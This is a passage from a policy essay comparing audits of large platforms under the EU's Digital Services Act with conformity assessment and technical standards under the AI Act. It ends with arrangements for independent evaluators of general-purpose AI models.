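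Albert asks whether X's change of auditor means that the audit system has already been captured. X may have had ordinary reasons for the change, such as price, and AliExpress moved *to* FTI in the same round. Even so, X rejected its auditor's criticism, replaced the auditor and received a report without that criticism, and nothing in the DSA prevented this. This is the closest the record comes to the auditor shopping that Terzis and colleagues feared.

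FTI was less strict on other points. It accepted X's arrangements for giving researchers access to public data, which the Commission preliminarily found non-compliant. It also found that X met its duty to send its moderation decisions to the Commission's public database. Zornetta points out that X's report listed 19,828 automated decisions for that period, but the database contained none from X marked as automated.

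### Leaving investigated matters to the Commission

BDO declined to judge the ten provisions, following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group advises auditors that in many cases they should not reach a conclusion on an obligation while the Commission is investigating the platform's compliance with it. For this reason, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received disclaimers on systemic risk in the first round. In its audit of Facebook, EY left out 14 provisions.

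The auditors' stated reason is that the Commission may have important evidence they have not seen. Albert suspects that they also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Both concerns are understandable. An auditor needs sufficient evidence for reasonable assurance, and an open investigation is a sign that some of it may be missing.

Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, argues that auditors have no legal basis for declining to assess matters under investigation. Article 37 requires them to assess compliance and makes no exception for such matters. If the evidence is sensitive, the platform can redact the published report, but the auditor must still do the work. EY could not blame its client either, since it wrote that Facebook had "cooperated fully". Holznagel also reads the audit rules as treating an investigation as a reason for doubt, which should lead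 to more testing.

Holznagel has the stronger argument. The auditors can answer that Article 37(5) lets them give no opinion if they explain why, but that provision deals with things an auditor is unable to audit, and EY had access to Facebook's systems and staff. Researchers, former employees and competitors may also have evidence that an auditor has not seen, and auditors do not stop work because of that. The Commission had not formally taken a position when Albert wrote in late 2025.

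FTI's work for Pornhub shows that an auditor can reach a conclusion while the Commission is still investigating. Pornhub refuses to verify ages across its site, arguing that age checks would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI rejected this argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors in both 2025 and 2026. After FTI's 2025 verdict, the Commission reached the same conclusion in its preliminary findings. Pornhub did not change its policy, but it kept FTI as its auditor after the first verdict.

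### How the auditors tested

In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) compared EY's first-round audits of YouTube, Facebook and Instagram with KPMG's audit of TikTok. They chose three rules that depend on how an algorithm behaves, and could study only the public versions of the reports.

Article 27(3) requires platforms that offer several recommender options to let users switch between them. For YouTube, EY compared the recommendations before and after changing the settings. For Facebook and Instagram, it checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach. KPMG wrote that it could not determine whether TikTok's settings had worked throughout the year, because it did not have evidence on every change to the system. Solarova and colleagues note that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while the other platforms received passing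 conclusions based on evidence that was no stronger.

Article 28(2) bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows with "reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. EY reported that YouTube sorted minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no method or error rate. At Meta's two platforms, the accepted test of reasonable certainty was the age users had entered. Meta showed no advertisements to users who said they were under 18, but this does not protect minors who enter an adult age.

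Article 26(3) of the DSA bans ad targeting based on sensitive data such as health or political opinions. EY confirmed that YouTube did not offer advertisers these categories, and at Meta it noted that contracts made advertisers responsible for the data they used. KPMG tested whether TikTok blocked forbidden keywords. None of these checks would detect an advertiser who reached the same people by targeting seemingly harmless interests.

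All four audits followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work on anything other than historical financial information. Auditors using the standard inspect documents, watch procedures, question staff, seek confirmation from third parties and repeat procedures themselves. Solarova and colleagues argue that these techniques suit ledgers and approval systems, which stay the same until somebody changes them, whereas a recommender system keeps learning. The criticism is fair, but it applies more to the audits than to the standard, because an auditor who repeats a procedure could do so with test accounts over several weeks.

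The researchers propose an example audit, which they have not yet run. Automated accounts would pose as users aged 14 to 17 and 18 to 25, with the same mix of interests, genders and countries in both age groups. Each account would first build a history by watching videos on its topic, then use the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days. The researchers would count the advertisements that match each account's interests. If the accounts posing as minors did not see significantly fewer of these than the adult accounts, the researchers would conclude that the platform is profiling minors.

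The last step needs work. A small experiment can miss a real difference, and the two groups would also look alike on a platform that profiled nobody. An advertisement for a game may appear because of the video beside it, whoever is watching. A better test would compare fourteen-year-olds who have a gaming history with fourteen-year-olds who have none, while both watch the same videos. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge other problems, including simulated users who behave unnaturally and results that are hard to replicate. Still, even a rough version would provide evidence about what the platform does, which most of the audits lack.

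The auditors acknowledged this gap. EY's report on YouTube gives no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of its algorithms, and Holznagel found similar statements in KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn. EY's contract with Meta also ruled out opinions on legal interpretation. For many duties, EY copied the text of the DSA as its audit criteria and added Meta's own definitions where they existed. Under one of these definitions, a Facebook user posts illegal content "frequently" only after seven violations in a year, and the penalty is a 24-hour block on the account in the country concerned. EY did not say whether it thought this was good enough. Terzis and colleagues expected platforms and auditors to negotiate the benchmarks, but in this audit EY seems to have left them to Meta.

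Auditors did much better at checking numbers. Zornetta examined how auditors in the first round handled platforms' reports on their content moderation. Deloitte recalculated Zalando's figures with Zalando's own method and got different results. It also found errors in Booking.com's count of government orders to remove illegal products. EY found that YouTube had missed its own four-day deadline for 14% of the decisions it sent to the Commission's database. Such checks are close to traditional auditing. But few auditors compared the platforms' reports with that database, as outsiders had already done for X.

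### What readers can find out about an audit

Terzis and colleagues recommended that audit reports name the team, publish the contract, list any refusals of access and give the timetable of the work. BDO's report on X falls short of most of these recommendations. The official template asks for each team member's name, but BDO withheld the names "for privacy purposes" and offered them on request. Under the heading for its contract with X, the report has only the word "confidential". EY and Meta published at least part of their contract, so Holznagel was able to quote it.

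BDO lists 24 August 2024 and 30 June 2025 as the start and end of its audit, but these are the dates of the period it examined. It agreed its engagement letter seven months after the first date, so a reader cannot tell how long the work took. Refusals of access are also hard to find. The template has a heading for matters the auditor could not audit but none for requests the platform turned down, so a reader learns about X's missing data assessment only from FTI's discussion of the relevant duty. BDO also states that, as far as the law allows, it accepts responsibility for its work only to X.

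### New benchmarks and a new kind of service

Platforms have had less freedom to set their own benchmarks on child safety since July 2025, when the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors. Under these guidelines, a user's stated age is no longer sufficient proof of age. Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, expected platforms to follow the guidelines or explain why not, and auditors to challenge the explanations. The 2026 reports partly confirm this, as most companies now measure their child protection against the guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, but they give auditors an outside standard, which Terzis and colleagues thought they would lack.

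EY excluded the design and operation of algorithms from its YouTube audit. The same exclusion would be a bigger problem in ChatGPT's first audit, due around the end of 2027, because it would leave little to audit.

On 4 December 2026 the Commission opened an evaluation of the DSA. The evaluation would be a good occasion to decide whether auditors may skip matters under investigation. The Commission wrote the audit rules itself, so it could settle this without amending the Act.

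## The AI Act: self-assessment, testing bodies and technical standards

The AI Act applies the kind of checks used in product safety law to high-risk AI systems. Under that law, a company that sells toys or lifts in the EU must establish that they meet the legal requirements before putting the CE mark on them. High-risk AI systems include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and law enforcement. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must reduce its risks, examine the training data for bias, make human oversight possible and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Conformity assessment is the process of checking that the provider has met these requirements.

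Article 43 determines who carries out the check. In seven of the eight areas, the provider does it alone. The exception is biometrics, which covers identifying people at a distance, sorting them by sensitive traits and recognising their emotions. A biometrics provider may assess itself if it has applied harmonised standards that cover all the requirements. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request. If the standards don't exist, or the provider has followed only part of them, it must use a notified body, which is a testing organisation that a member state has authorised.

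### A hiring tool and a face recognition system

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. It writes technical documentation on how the software works, what data it was built from and how it performed in tests. Under Annex VI, the company then checks that its quality management system (its internal procedures for design, testing and monitoring) complies with the Act, that the software as documented meets the Act's requirements, and that the design process matches the documentation. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the software in an EU database. Nobody outside the company has to examine the software before employers start using it. A national authority can demand the documentation later, but it will usually need a reason to single out this software.

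Suppose another company sells a remote biometric identification system, which compares faces on a stadium's cameras with a list of banned fans. Unless the company has applied harmonised standards to every requirement, it must follow Annex VII. A notified body then examines the company's quality management system and documentation, with access to the training and test data. If the company's tests do not satisfy the notified body, the body must run its own, and as a last resort it can demand access to the model. The company may choose any notified body, unless the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, in which case a public authority takes on the role.

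Once standards cover all the requirements, however, the provider can avoid this procedure by applying them, even if it sells face recognition to the police.

| | DSA audit | Hiring tool | Biometric system without full standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is checked | A platform's compliance over the past year | Quality system, documentation and design process | Quality system and documentation, with tests if needed |
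| When | Every year | Before sale, and after substantial changes | Before sale and after substantial changes, with periodic follow-up audits |
| By whom | An auditor the platform chooses | The provider | A notified body the provider chooses, or a public authority |
| Who pays | The platform | The provider | The provider |
| What is published | The audit report, with redactions | A database entry and the declaration of conformity | The same, plus the certificate; police and border systems go in a non-public section |

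The AI Act is weakest compared with the DSA in what it lets the public see, which is the last row of the table. Readers of BDO's audit of X could at least see which ten provisions BDO had declined to judge. A rejected job applicant who looks up the hiring tool will find the provider's declaration that the tool complies, but not the assessment behind it.

### How rare outside checks are

Terzis and colleagues expected the AI Act to require outside checks only very rarely. They were right about systems for hiring, credit scoring and school admissions, which providers still assess themselves under the law as amended in 2026. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes a new list of what notified bodies can be authorised to assess, and the only Annex III systems on it are the three biometric kinds.

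They generalised too much about regulated products. Most medical software that informs diagnosis or treatment already needs a notified body under the EU's medical device rules, and under the amended Article 43(3) the AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside check if it has applied harmonised standards. If the AI Act's high-risk rules cover the product, the manufacturer may skip the check only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or specifications that the Commission issues in their place, covering all the Act's requirements for the AI system. Until such standards or specifications exist, the AI Act can therefore lead to an outside check that the product law alone would not require. The amendment also states that manufacturers need not choose an outside assessment only because a product contains high-risk AI, which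 is hard to reconcile with that condition. The amendment moved machinery into a group of products to which most of the Act does not directly apply.

For a small group of systems, the amendment also changes who appoints the outside assessor. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces some of the Act, is now responsible for outside assessments of high-risk systems built into very large platforms, and of many systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. The Commission appoints a notified body to do this work on its behalf, and the body can lose the task immediately if it performs badly. The provider still pays the notified body directly.

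By choosing the assessor, the Commission does half of what the researchers in Gujarat did when they assigned pollution auditors to factories and paid them from a central pool. This will affect few companies because few systems need an outside assessment. But if a very large platform offered an emotion recognition tool, the Commission could choose the AI Act assessor for that one feature while the platform chose its own DSA auditor for everything else. It is hard to see a reason for this difference.

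### Delays and the supply of testing bodies

Companies do not yet have to do any of this. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* explains the delay as a way to have technical standards and support in place before enforcement begins.

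The delay also has a lasting effect, because systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and stays much the same might never need a conformity assessment. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

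The amendment also changed how notified bodies are authorised. A body that already tests medical devices or other regulated products can assess the AI in them if the authorities have checked its independence and competence against parts of the AI Act. It must apply for designation under the AI Act itself by 28 January 2028. Biometrics has no comparable group of experienced testers, so a shortage is more likely there.

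Product-testing companies such as Germany's TÜV firms are the most likely to become notified bodies. The role would suit the Big Four badly because notified bodies may not do consultancy work that could compromise their independence. The accounting firms can still advise the many providers that assess themselves, which is probably the larger market. National authorities must monitor notified bodies and can suspend or withdraw their authorisation, whereas nobody has comparable powers over DSA auditors.

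### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

The fraud at Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) is a closer precedent for this system than Enron. PIP, a French company, made silicone breast implants for several hundred thousand women. For years it filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had assessed PIP's design file and quality system since the late 1990s. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and PIP hid the evidence. The French medical regulator uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

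A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but they had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left liability towards patients to national law.

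National courts reached different conclusions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the patient's claim in 2017, but in another PIP case in 2020 it accepted that patients could in principle sue a notified body. In France, a court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed this in 2015, and France's highest civil court set the reversal aside in 2018. The Paris Court of Appeal found the firm negligent in 2021, eleven years after the fraud came to light.

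TÜV Rheinland's visits failed because PIP showed it one product and sold another. An AI provider could do this more easily than an implant maker, by getting one version of a model certified and then changing the model. The AI Act requires providers to report such changes to the notified body, but a dishonest provider would not. After the scandal, the EU made unannounced inspections compulsory for medical devices. It seems not to have applied this lesson in the AI Act, whose Annex VII provides for periodic audits but does not mention unannounced ones. However, the annex requires notified bodies to run their own tests when the provider's are inadequate, and testers can query a deployed AI system far more cheaply than they can cut open implants.

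### The power of standards writers

The hiring example has no outside assessor to deceive or influence, so the requirements themselves matter more. The AI Act requires the provider to look for bias and take appropriate measures against it, but sets no limit on how differently the tool may treat two groups. Suppose the tool shortlists 30% of male applicants and 24% of female applicants. The women's rate is 80% of the men's, so the tool just passes the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that American regulators adopted in 1978. A European standard could adopt that rule. It could instead require that equally qualified men and women have the same chance of being shortlisted, a test the tool might fail. Or it could let the provider choose a measure and write down the reasons, in which case the company would set its own benchmark, much as platforms do under the DSA.

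The people who draft a technical standard settle a question for every hiring tool whose maker follows it, while an auditor decides about one client at a time. Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, following it creates a presumption of conformity, so an authority that disagrees has to show why the system still breaks the law. Companies may use a different method, but they must then defend it. In a September 2025 letter opening an inquiry into the AI standards, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, noted that the drafters would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical choices.

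The experts who write the AI Act's technical standards sit on Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, created in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint them. The European Commission described how the committee works in its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman. Seven Commission officials attend as observers, but they do not vote or draft. Consumer, trade union, environmental and small-business organisations also take part, with EU funding. Some have real influence. For example, Small Business Standards chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

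Finding out whom the individual experts work for is much harder. The committee's internal platform records only the national body that appointed each expert, and its code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from official records whether the Big Four have staff on the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the inquiry, estimated in January 2025 that 55% of members came from companies or consultancies. The Commission points to a later questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. The experts' affiliations remain uncertain because the Commission has no official statistics and an "independent" expert could be a consultant with AI companies as clients.

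### One finished standard

The first standard from this work was EN 18286, on quality management systems, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal in October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It helps the hiring company with one part of its self-assessment. With EN 18286 alone, the biometrics company, like every biometrics provider, would still need a notified body, because Article 43 lets providers avoid one only if they apply standards covering the system itself, such as its data, accuracy and human oversight. Terzis and colleagues' prediction will therefore come true for biometrics only when JTC 21 finishes its work.

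The history of EN 18286 also shows that the Commission can resist standards bodies. Adopting ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, would have saved time, but the Commission rejected it for this purpose because its concept of risk and its overall objective differed from the AI Act's. ISO's management standards generally deal with risks to an organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act deals with harm to other people. For example, a company that insures itself against lawsuits from rejected applicants reduces its own risk but not the harm to the applicants.

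In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail and how they fitted together. Their checklist requires reproducible tests and clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. If the Commission enforces the checklist strictly, a bias standard that only requires providers to choose a measure of bias should not pass.

### The Ombudsman's suggestions and the defence of standards

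The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records no maladministration, since the Commission had taken steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But Anjinho encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more openness and made several suggestions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) publicised the outcome two days later, under a headline that makes it sound a little stronger than it was. In April Anjinho had wanted to explore whether the Commission has legal means to *require* more transparency, but the inquiry ended with non-binding encouragement.

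The Commission's defence of the system has some merit. Since 1985, EU product laws have set out essential requirements and left the technical details to standards, because legislators cannot write or update test procedures for every product. Writing such procedures for the AI Act requires people who build AI systems, many of whom work for AI companies. Standards bodies work by consensus, and anyone can comment on a draft during a public enquiry before national bodies vote on it. A small company that follows the finished standard knows what authorities expect without hiring lawyers to interpret the word "appropriate". Not all consumer groups oppose the system. ANEC, which represents consumers in standards work, helped to write EN 18286, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) presents that standard as a stronger safeguard against unsafe and unfair AI.

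Most of this argument does not require keeping the committee's membership secret. The Commission is probably right that the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude AI providers, but an expert from Microsoft could declare that employer and stay on the committee. The Commission also argues that disclosing drafts and minutes would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards, but this does not justify withholding a list of employers.

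The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public has a right of access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission applies the ruling only to standards already cited in the Official Journal, so the public gets access only after the important choices have been made. When American accountants wrote their own auditing standards, the public at least knew which profession was writing them.

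### Evaluators of general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, do not go through conformity assessment. The Act places separate duties on providers of the most capable models because of "systemic risk", its term for the risk of large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. These providers must evaluate their models. Until harmonised standards exist, they can rely on a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

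Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models as well. They can skip this if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed, or if they searched properly for evaluators and found none. The second exception is understandable because the field has few qualified evaluators, but a company that offers poor terms is also more likely to find none. The code leaves the choice of evaluator to the company.

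Some companies have since gone further by agreement. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI then described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

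Anthropic likened METR's staff to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners work for a public regulator that the bank cannot send away. Even so, METR has not behaved like a captured auditor. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the period up to October 2025. In a separate review, METR criticised the company's August risk report for understating the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check the estimate. The code of practice does not oblige Anthropic to keep METR or to give its next evaluator the same access.
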